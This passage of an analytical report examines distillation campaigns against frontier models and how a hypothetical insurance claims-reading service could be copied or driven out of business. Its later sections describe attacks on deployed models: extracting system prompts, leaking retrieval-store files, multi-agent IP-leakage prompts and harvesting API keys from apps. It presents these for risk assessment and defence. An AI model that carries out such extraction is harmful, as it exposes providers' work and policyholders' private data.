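Shared intermediaries make it harder to count each company's requests. Anthropic reported in February that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September it found that some accounts in the pools it associated with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to Uren, the market behind these networks also serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China who just want to use Claude. So a request can't be attributed to a particular company just because it came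 through a suspicious account. Anthropic says it made its attributions with high confidence, but it has not explained how it divided the traffic on shared accounts.

OpenAI was more cautious and disclosed less. It linked only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, and was not sure the rest belonged to the same operation. Johnson points out that it gave no technical evidence for the link, so readers have only OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI told him it was withholding details "for security reasons", which is believable, since publishing the giveaways would help the next copier avoid them.

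The two developers' accounts partly corroborate each other. In its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek doing much the same thing to Claude. They saved a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, opened a new session and had Claude turn the reference back into text. Both developers caught what looks like the same trick in the same summer, and both connected it with Moonshot. However, their accounts are not fully independent, because US developers exchange information about distillation through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic acknowledged that partners' observations had supported some of its February attributions.

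### What outsiders cannot check

No outsider can examine the logs, the list of accounts or the rule for what counts as an exchange. The developer itself can see the answers its model gives but not the training, which happens on someone else's computers.

Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to improve three generations of its Qwen models, but does not explain how it knows. The evidence may come from Claude's traffic. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models, and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Requests like these could contain the code that fed Claude's answers into a new model. If so, Anthropic has much better evidence than it has published.

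The government's advisory raises more doubts because some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions, but a campaign that ended mid-year would still have ended before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can query without a false identity because OpenAI published its weights.

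They also state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's own account of Moonshot, published the same month, names only the Opus models as targets. Intelligence agencies may well know things that Anthropic does not. But the advisory reads like a compilation of several sources that were not fully reconciled, so its lists of models deserve less weight than its general accusation.

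Published papers are the only kind of evidence that anyone can read. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. AsiaOne reports both cases. The second paper, written by Alibaba's own staff, establishes that the company has trained models on a US competitor's answers. Neither paper establishes that there was a covert campaign of 151 million exchanges, for which Anthropic's logs remain the only evidence.

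### What the accused and the critics reply

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions, and most of the public defence has come from the Chinese government. On July 27, responding to reports that Washington was considering sanctions, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the accusations "lack factual and legal bases" and amount to "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu that month, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told US officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

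The ministry made one factual argument, that Chinese models have come out at around the same time as the leading American ones. This is evidence against a Chinese company having copied a US model released the same week. It doesn't rule out copying the previous US model, and a company that can redirect its queries to a new model within a day need not be far behind.

The charge of a double standard has more merit. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) notes that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and no one in Washington called it theft. Its other example is weaker. The US company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not mention it. The omission was embarrassing, but Moonshot had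 published the weights, and further training of an open-weight model is not distillation.

Critics also object that the accusers trained on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, asked how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. The comparison may well affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is not evidence about whether MiniMax sent 13 million requests.

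The accusers have interests that affect how far their evidence can be trusted. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. According to Fudan University's analysis, US developers also have a commercial motive, because they spend billions of dollars on training and want the government to protect that investment from cheap competitors. Fudan, as a Chinese university, is not neutral either. The accusers' interests are a good reason to distrust their descriptions of the copying and any claim about what it achieved, but a weaker reason to distrust the basic counts, since it would be reckless to invent a campaign and blame it on a named company with shares listed in New York, as Alibaba is.

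### Is distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI?

The agencies write that distilling US models is "the critical core" of development at the Chinese companies involved, rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company took.

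The size of a copying campaign is a poor guide to its importance. In the s1 experiment, training on 1,000 well-chosen examples worked nearly as well as training on 59,000, and Liu and colleagues saw no reliable gain from sending more queries. A small campaign can therefore matter a great deal, and most of the queries in a huge one can be redundant. We can tell from the number of exchanges how much a company wanted the answers, and perhaps how cheaply it got them, but not what its model would have been like without them.

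A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without answers from US models. Only the companies could run this test, and none has published one. The closest evidence is DeepSeek's experiment with its own models, in which a student model did far better after learning from R1 than after reinforcement learning alone. This explains why a company would want a stronger teacher. It also shows that a company can train such a teacher and distil from it without help from Claude, although the agencies believe that R1 itself had help.

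*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides some better evidence of dependence on distillation. It reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its flagship model, partly because US developers had become better at blocking distillation. If so, distillation was contributing to the model's development. But the explanation comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to The Business Times, which published the article. The article gives at least as much weight to chips. New US restrictions on computing power could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas data centres.

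The main rival explanation is that these companies do a lot of their own research and engineering. Fudan University's analysis lists DeepSeek's methods for making attention (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) more efficient, and its use of designs in which only some of the model's weights are active at a time. A company cannot learn such designs from Claude's answers, because the answers do not contain them. The analysis also credits Chinese training data and reinforcement learning, but these are harder to separate from copying, because companies can use a US model to produce the data and grade the answers. Anthropic accuses several companies of doing so.

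The US official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Researchers outside the labs tend towards the more modest view. Nathan Lambert, whom the Fudan analysis cites, prefers to call the practice "synthetic data", which makes it one of many ingredients in training. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, but they presented this as a danger, not as the current state of Chinese AI.

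Anthropic's February wording was also more careful than the government's. The company attributed the Chinese companies' advances "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. That is plausible for particular skills such as coding and agentic work, because the campaigns concentrated on them and controlled experiments show that student models can learn narrow skills well. The evidence published so far does not support the government's stronger phrase, "critical core". Distillation has probably saved these companies time and money, but nobody outside them can yet quantify the savings.

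### How much of this applies to an ordinary provider?

Every target in this record is a frontier developer. This is partly because Anthropic has a team of investigators looking for such campaigns, while a company like the claims reader does not, so copying there is less likely to be found. It is also because Alibaba and Moonshot wanted general skills for their own models and have no obvious use for a system that summarises insurance claims.

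If someone copies the claims reader, it will probably be a competitor or a customer, and they would need far fewer requests than these campaigns used. The previous section imagined a competitor collecting 10,000 claim summaries. Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest in Anthropic's table, was 40 times that size, and at its peak Alibaba was sending Claude 10,000 requests about every five minutes. A small copier wouldn't produce many of the signs that exposed these campaigns, such as hundreds of accounts acting in coordination. It would need only one account, and submitting 10,000 claims over a few months might look like a good customer's normal use.

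The claims reader sells to a handful of companies under signed contracts, so unlike Anthropic, it knows who holds each account and does not have to deduce it from payment cards and network addresses. But it may not know who else is using its own account with the model developer. The proxy services in Anthropic's report often run on API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and they could use a provider's key in the same way.

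## How do services built on a model become a route for copying, or a target?

A copier can reach a developer's model through a provider's account, or can copy what the provider has added. Anthropic and US agencies have described real campaigns that went through providers' accounts, but have published little about the companies whose accounts the copiers used. The evidence that copiers can take a provider's own additions comes mostly from experiments, some of them on live products.

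### Stolen keys

The developer bills the claims reader for every request that carries its API key, whoever sent it.

Anthropic does not say how many stolen keys it found behind the proxy services, or how they were stolen. Another part of its September report describes one way to collect such keys. A French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic links to the extortion gang ShinyHunters, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. The search ran on ten rented servers and sent each working password or key straight to a Telegram group.

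The same gang also stole companies' AI keys from their software vendors, and one of those keys stayed in use for about three weeks. The gang used it to break into other organisations rather than for distillation, but a key works equally well for either. Some providers ask customers to supply their own key to the developer's API. If the claims reader did that, a break-in at the claims reader would expose the insurer's account as well as its own.

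The claims reader might not notice from its request count that someone else was using its key. Suppose the insurer's 400 adjusters each submit 25 claims a day, which makes 10,000 requests. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of at most about 860 each. An extra 860 requests would raise the claims reader's daily count by less than 9%, and claims from a windy weekend might raise it as much.

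The bill would change more. The day's 10,000 summaries would still cost $125, but if the thief's answers average 2,000 tokens, four times the length of a summary, 860 of them would add $43, or about a third. A provider that counts only requests could easily miss this, but one that also tracks tokens per request probably would not.

### Copying through the product

A copier with a login to the claims-reading service does not need the service's API key, because the service's software sends users' text to the frontier model under the service's own name.

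The narrower a product is, the less useful it is for copying the underlying model. A general office assistant will answer questions about mathematics or code, so it gives access to most of what the model can do. The claims reader returns claim summaries, so a company that wants general reasoning would have to override the model's instructions on every request. Buying access from a proxy would be simpler. The claims reader is a much better source for someone who wants to copy the summaries themselves.

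The developer has little chance of spotting such a user, because the claims reader's software sends every request under the same key, without the user's name. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs have an optional field for a coded user identifier. If the provider fills it in, the developer can tell users apart without learning who they are.

Without it, an honest provider can look much like a reseller. Anthropic investigated an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and found a reseller using it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. The claims reader's account also carries tens of thousands of requests a week from people the developer cannot see, but the claims reader's provider can identify those people.

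Reading individual requests also may not show whether a customer is copying the model. In another of Anthropic's cases, an app studio used Claude to play invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Distillation is hard to detect for the same reason, since a request to summarise a burst-pipe claim looks the same whether an adjuster needs the summary or a competitor is building a training set.

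### Cloud platforms and routers

Intermediaries between the provider and the developer hide more about the user. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes Chinese companies sending requests through developers' own APIs, through cloud platforms and through aggregators, its word for routers, that automatically obscure user details. The companies deliberately spread their requests across several of these channels, and their software switches to another when one blocks them. Each developer, cloud platform or aggregator may see only part of a campaign, so the agencies want them to compare records.

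Privacy settings can have the same effect. Under zero data retention, the company that runs the model does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used US infrastructure and a zero-retention service that hid the content. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users still reached Claude through zero-retention partners. They wanted help with research and were not distilling Claude, but someone trying to copy the model could use the same arrangement.

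If the claims reader chooses zero retention to protect its medical notes and also buys model access through a router, its own logs may be the only lasting record of which user asked what.

### The trade in transcripts

A company can also train on a model's answers without querying the model, by buying other people's conversations with it. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save their users' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts.

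The transcripts that SenseTime bought came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold the logs. The claims reader could fairly be called a third-party application. A dishonest provider could sell its customers' conversations directly, and an honest provider could choose a router for its low prices, only for the router to log and sell them. Anthropic doesn't name the vendors or applications, or say how many transcripts there were, so readers can't tell how common this is.

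MiniMax's shell company has no obvious connection to MiniMax and does not disclose its owner. Its proxy offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's, so Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations for training. This is plausible, since an ordinary reseller would have good commercial reasons to offer cheap Chinese models too. However, Anthropic does not report having traced the proxy's transcripts into a MiniMax model.

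A model developer can also use its customers' requests to collect training data from a competitor's model. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek relayed requests only from some users who had connected its models to coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, then replayed their sessions through Claude to get better training examples.

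Many of the sessions Xiaomi used came through routers popular in the United States and Europe. These sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages, though Anthropic had no indication that Americans' data was among them. In Moonshot's case, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise pasted in internal code and working credentials from several large companies, believing that only Moonshot's Kimi model would receive them.

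The danger for the claims reader comes from letting a router pick the cheapest adequate model. The router might send a claim to a host that keeps it, forwards it to a second developer and adds the exchange to a training set. Two companies that the insurer has never heard of would then have the policyholder's medical notes. The claims reader would have no reason to investigate, because the summary it received would be good.

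### American companies that sell training data

Chinese developers also buy training material openly. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In their third finding, as published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they discuss copying through the interface and add that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models".

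The figure given with this finding is about $500 million a year. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), that is how much the six largest Chinese AI labs spend with American data-labelling firms. Nobody has published a separate figure for each kind of data. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) points out that the committees took the number from Forbes and present it as reported, not confirmed. The House report therefore draws official attention to the estimate but is not a second source for it.

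Most of what these firms sell is new work. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how they build simulated workplaces where a model can practise a job, and pay specialists to write the tasks and grading rules. A convincing imitation of an office messaging system costs around $300,000. Selling such a simulation to a Chinese developer is not distillation. Dagher wants the government to ban these sales and complains that almost no law covers them.

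The vendors now use frontier models to produce data and to judge other models' attempts. The chief executive of Mercor, one of the largest vendors, has confirmed that it spends more on tokens than on its staff. Some of what a vendor sells may therefore contain answers from Claude or GPT, and the buyer could train on them without opening an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither Dagher nor the press accounts establish that this material reaches Chinese developers, or how much of it does. If it does, the vendor is a route for copying Claude or GPT, as is an application that sells its logs, even if the vendor has a genuine account and pays its bills.

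### What users can extract from the provider's own service

The claims reader's additions are more exposed than the frontier model's weights, because the model receives some of them as text with every user request.

#### The system prompt

A language model receives the provider's instructions and the user's text as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to prioritize the instructions and keep them private, but no hard barrier separates them from the user's text, so a suitably worded request can lead the model to repeat them. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its rules, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine.

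The closest thing to a real-world case involving an ordinary provider is a lawsuit that OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search tool for doctors, filed against its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had signed in with another person's medical credentials and then prompted the tool to reveal its system prompt. This is only one side's account, but it shows that at least one provider considers its prompt worth suing over.

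A competitor who obtained the claims reader's prompt could run it the next day on the same leased model, but the summaries would not draw on the store of past claims.

#### The retrieval store

Retrieved documents leak for the same reason, since the software places them in the same sequence. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tested 25 randomly chosen "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users had customised with their own instructions and files. They extracted text from the files of all 25, using at most two queries each.

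With 100 queries, they also recovered, word for word, 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The collection's larger size therefore did not protect its contents, though an attacker would need more queries to get everything.

Suppose the claims reader's store holds 20,000 past claims of 400 words each, or 8 million words. At 470 words a query, the higher of the two rates, copying all of it would take about 17,000 queries, even if no text was returned twice. That is a lot of work for a competitor, and at $1 a claim it would cost $17,000. But one query might be enough to expose a person's medical history, which would be a breach of privacy.

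*Silent Leaks*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that explores a document store entirely through ordinary-looking questions. An assistant running on a substitute store built from the answers performed about as well as the original assistant.

#### The behaviour of a fine-tuned model

The classifier's weights never leave the claims reader's servers, so a user can only imitate what it does. Jahan and Sun (2025) did something similar with Meditron-7B, a medical model, in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They sent it 48,000 queries, kept 25,000 of the answers and trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on them. They reported that the Llama model closely followed Meditron-7B on ordinary medical questions, and put the cost at $12.

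Meditron is an open-weight model, so the 48,000 queries to it required no per-answer payment to a provider. At the claims reader's price of $1 per answer, the same number of queries would cost $48,000, well below one engineer's annual salary. A task as narrow as sorting claims would probably need fewer queries.

The copy was also less safe than the original. It gave harmful answers 86% of the time on prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 66% for Meditron. The researchers had collected only harmless exchanges, and the copy had not learned from them when to refuse.

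#### An agent's procedures

The claims reader might add an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps using other software. The agent could check the policy, look up the weather on the day of the damage, compare repair prices and then decide whether a person should see the file. The order of these steps and the rules for moving between them would be worth copying, perhaps more than any one prompt.

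*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang et al., 2025) describes an attack meant to recover the design of applications in which several agents pass work to one another. The attacker has access only to the application's public input and its final answer. The attack gets each agent to add information about itself to what it passes on, until the last agent shows it all to the user. Wang and colleagues built 810 test applications, and the attack recovered the agents' instructions with an average success rate of 87% and their arrangement with 92%. They also tried it on applications built with two commercial tools, Coze and CrewAI. Most of the 810 test applications were probably simpler than a commercial product, and an attacker could extract less from a product that returns only a fixed form with no free text.

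### Which records would reveal the copying?

| What is happening | Record that would show it | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else uses the claims reader's key | The developer's usage total is higher than the claims reader's own log | Anthropic reports it in real campaigns |
| A user collects answers through the product | Requests and tokens for each login | Anthropic reports resellers behind single accounts, but no case inside an ordinary provider's product |
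| An intermediary keeps or sells transcripts | None that the claims reader or the insurer holds | Anthropic reports it in real campaigns |
| A user extracts the system prompt | Answers that repeat passages from the prompt | Bing Chat in 2023, and the allegation against Pathway |
| A user copies the retrieval store | The list of past claims fetched for each login | Experiments, including on live GPTs |
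| A user imitates the classifier | Series of claims that differ in one detail, or that match no real policy | Experiments |
| A user reconstructs an agent's procedures | The log of the agent's steps, and answers that describe them | Experiments |

The first check compares the claims reader's log of requests with the developer's bill. If its software logged 200,000 requests in a month and the developer billed it for 217,000, either someone else sent the other 17,000 or the software has a fault. The claims reader needs the developer's count to spot the difference, and the developer needs the log because it does not know what the claims reader meant to send. The check is harder when requests go through a router, which may provide only a combined bill for several models.

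For most of the others, the claims reader has to link each request to a login. The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and a provider can apply the same test to its users. The retrieval log may be even more revealing, because an adjuster who handles water damage will repeatedly call up similar past claims, while someone copying the store will retrieve nearly every type of claim and avoid repeats.

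The insurer can help detect invented claims, because it knows which policy numbers exist. If a login submits 300 claims a week that don't appear in the insurer's own system, either an adjuster is testing the product or someone else is using the adjuster's password. This check fails when the insurer itself is doing the copying. It would submit real claims through its adjusters at the usual rate and save the summaries, as it has to anyway, so nothing in the claims reader's logs would look unusual.

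## Can copying put a provider out of business, and what does that do to its customers?

Suppose that nobody notices the copying and a competitor starts selling a product built on its copy of the claims reader. The usual fear is that this ruins the claims reader and leaves the insurer without a service. For that to happen, six things have to follow one another:

1. Someone makes a copy that is good enough to sell.
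2. They sell it for less than the original.
3. The provider has to cut its own price.
4. The lower price wipes out its profit.
5. The provider runs out of money or sells itself.
6. The customer loses the service.

There is good evidence that cheap near-equivalents of leading models appear within months, but much weaker evidence that they force existing sellers to cut prices. None of the accounts of copying described so far includes a provider that failed as a result.

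### Cheap rivals, copied or not

Copying works fairly well for narrow tasks such as sorting claims. Google has warned that this is a commercial risk for providers, not only for frontier developers. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* quotes Google's hypothetical example, in which a competitor copies a custom model for analysing financial data and creates a derivative product.

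A provider that leases today's best general-purpose model can expect an open-weight equivalent in roughly three to six months, at least on benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but was by then 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

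Copying may shorten that wait, but cheap rivals would probably exist without it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3, and none of the accusations described earlier involve Meta. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) rated several other factors at least as important as distillation.

Price is a separate matter. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese models with their American contemporaries, in dollars per million tokens:

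| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 |

A company that saves money by copying can keep the saving instead of cutting its prices. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers of R1 and Kimi K3 of distilling Claude, but only R1's developer, DeepSeek, sold at a deep discount. R1's output cost less than a twentieth as much per token as o1-preview's. Kimi K3's cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Kimi K3 writes a lot of tokens, so running the same set of tests on it was only 29% cheaper.

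Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class costs about a sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier, which works out at a fall of about two thirds a year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

### Sellers lose customers before they cut prices

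The market price can fall without every seller lowering its own. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of individual model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year because new models kept offering more for the money. The list prices of models already on sale hardly changed, even after DeepSeek's release in January 2025.

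Older models lost market share instead. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4% left after a year. The market grew about twelvefold in that year, so the median version still on sale was earning roughly as much as before. For model developers, the chain tends to break at the third step, because a cheaper rival takes their growth without forcing them to cut prices.

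Estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price differ. Demirer and his co-authors put the short-run elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price cut increases usage by slightly more than 10%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, associates the same cut with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That estimate compares many different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it probably understates how many buyers would leave for an equally good but cheaper product. Some buyers do leave. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

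These figures come mostly from software developers who can switch models by editing one line of code. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested integrations to move more slowly. The insurer is that kind of customer, because it has connected its claims system to the product and trained its adjusters to use it. The claims reader would probably hear about a cheaper rival months before it lost the account.

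### The claims reader's accounts

Say the claims reader handles 10 million claims a year for four insurers of equal size and charges $1.00 per claim. Each claim costs it $0.30 in fees to the model developer and $0.35 in other variable costs, such as hosting and quality checks. Most of the $0.30 pays for the model to read long files, often more than once, while generating the text of a summary costs about a cent at list price. Salaries, offices and other fixed costs come to $3 million a year.

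Profit = claims × (price − variable cost per claim) − fixed costs

10 million × ($1.00 − $0.65) − $3 million = $0.5 million

Then a rival with a copied model offers the same service for $0.70. The claims reader has $5 million in the bank.

| What the claims reader does | Price | Variable cost | Yearly result | Cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, before the rival appears | $1.00 | $0.65 | +$0.5 million | n/a |
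| Matches the rival's price | $0.70 | $0.65 | −$2.5 million | 2 years |
| Matches it and switches to a model costing $0.10 a claim | $0.70 | $0.45 | −$0.5 million | 10 years |
| Keeps its price and loses one insurer | $1.00 | $0.65 | −$0.4 million | 13 years |
| Keeps its price and loses two insurers | $1.00 | $0.65 | −$1.25 million | 4 years |

The claims reader's ability to switch models matters more to its survival than the existence of the copy. Switching is worth $2 million a year, even though the rival and its copy stay the same. At $0.70 a claim, the claims reader would need 60 million claims a year to break even on its old model but only 12 million on the cheaper one. The lower volume is within reach, and so is the alternative of cutting its fixed costs by a sixth.

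Matching the rival's price can also cost more than losing customers. If the claims reader held its price and three of its four customers left, it would lose $2.1 million a year, less than it would lose by keeping all four at $0.70. Giving a discount only to the one insurer that threatens to leave would cost less than either.

Copying a model saves the rival development work and perhaps the developer's fees, but the rival must still pay for hosting, sales staff and customer support. If its model cost $0.10 a claim and its other costs equalled the claims reader's, it would also need 12 million claims a year to break even at a price of $0.70 a claim. A small rival could not hold that price for long unless its other costs were much lower or an investor was willing to cover its losses.

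### How easy is it to switch?

A new model can fail on instructions the old one followed well. The claims reader would have to rewrite its prompt, rerun its tests on old claims and perhaps ask each insurer for approval. Mozilla reports that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a difficulty with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

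The cheaper price might not last, either. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. If the price of the claims reader's new model rose from $0.10 to $0.30 a claim, the claims reader would again lose $2.5 million a year. In their foreword to the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen argue that Chinese developers plan such increases. They say that these developers sell at a heavy loss with state support, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairmen want to limit American dependence on these models. Their argument is weaker for models whose weights are already public under a permissive licence, because anyone may host them and the cost of renting chips therefore limits their price, as Taboga points out about R1.

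### The developer's model or the provider's own work

The claims reader could also profit from a copy. If a company distils the frontier model and publishes the result, the claims reader can lower its costs by switching to it. This leaves aside, for now, the risks of running on a copied model. If it had moved to the $0.10 model before any rival appeared, it would have earned $2.5 million a year instead of $0.5 million.

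The company would not keep all of that saving for long, because its competitors and customers can download the same weights. Nathan Lambert predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation, and reading insurance claims fits that description. A copy of the developer's model therefore makes the service cheaper to run but also easier to imitate, and competition should eventually pass most of the saving on to the insurers.

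If a competitor copies the claims reader's own additions, such as its classifier and the pattern of its summaries, the claims reader's costs stay the same but it loses one of its reasons for charging more than others. Troutman's *AI Defensibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to buying AI companies, describes most AI products as weakly protected by intellectual property rights alone and attributes their staying power to the surrounding data, users, workflows and market position. By that standard, the claims reader's best protection is its store of past claims, its connections to the insurers' systems and its signed contracts, all of which are harder to copy through a login than its summaries.

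Investors seem to have made a similar distinction when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Over two days, shares in Zhipu fell 35% and those in MiniMax fell 17%. Both companies depend heavily on selling models, and Kimi K3 gave their customers another one to choose from. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell about 1%. Taboga warns against attributing these falls to the release alone, because they coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

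### What has brought a provider down

Builder.ai, a British company whose software helped clients build apps with little or no coding, shows how quickly an AI vendor can fail. In October 2024 it borrowed $50 million from lenders led by Viola Credit. In May 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025), Viola took $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, leaving $5 million, and the company prepared to file for bankruptcy.

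The cause was debt and a bad forecast. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that Builder.ai told its lenders to expect $220 million of sales in 2024, but the real figure was about $50 million. In a statement published by Silicon Canals, the company said the lenders had taken more than $40 million, citing "technical covenant breaches", or broken loan conditions. None of these accounts mentions anyone copying its technology.

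The case does show a weakness in the claims reader's two-year estimate, which depends on its $5 million staying in the bank. If the claims reader had borrowed that money on the condition that it stay profitable, the first loss-making quarter after a price cut could let the lender take the money back. Copying might then put a company out of business even though it had enough cash to survive the price war.

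Anthropic, the developer with the most published evidence of being copied, is in good financial health. It had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to a period when its models compared less well with rival models, including a strong new one from OpenAI.

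A company must file an S-1 before selling shares to the public in the United States, and the filing has to list the main risks to the business. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Lawyers include any risk that might later give shareholders grounds to sue, so the list is a poor guide to what has already gone wrong. A warning about distillation in an S-1 would be evidence that the company worries about it, but would not establish that the company has lost money.

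The lack of known failures is only mildly reassuring, because a small provider that loses its customers to a cheaper product rarely finds out how the rival trained its model. A failure that began with copying could look like ordinary competition.

### What the insurer would lose

StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* reports that Builder.ai's failure stranded thousands of client businesses, including an education start-up that was a $65,000 client. The article is a weaker source than Bloomberg's reporting, but the problem it describes is familiar to anyone whose software runs on another company's servers.

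If the claims reader closed, the insurer's adjusters would have to read 10,000 files a day without summaries. If each summary saves five minutes, an adjuster with 25 claims a day would spend about two more hours reading.

The insurer would also lose the work it had put into connecting the two companies' systems: the link that sends each new file across, the logins, and the rules that move urgent claims to the front of the queue. A replacement that produced equally good summaries might still take months to install.

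The insurer would still have its original claims files. But its adjusters' corrections, the category assigned to each claim and the searchable store of past cases might exist only on the claims reader's servers. In a bankruptcy, an administrator would decide who could have them and how long to keep paying for the servers. An insurer with a recent export and a tested exit plan would be in a much better position.

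The insurer would probably lose any competitive edge before the claims reader went out of business. If the insurer settles claims faster than other insurers because of the claims reader, it loses that lead as soon as a competitor can buy an equally good copy, even if the claims reader stays in business.

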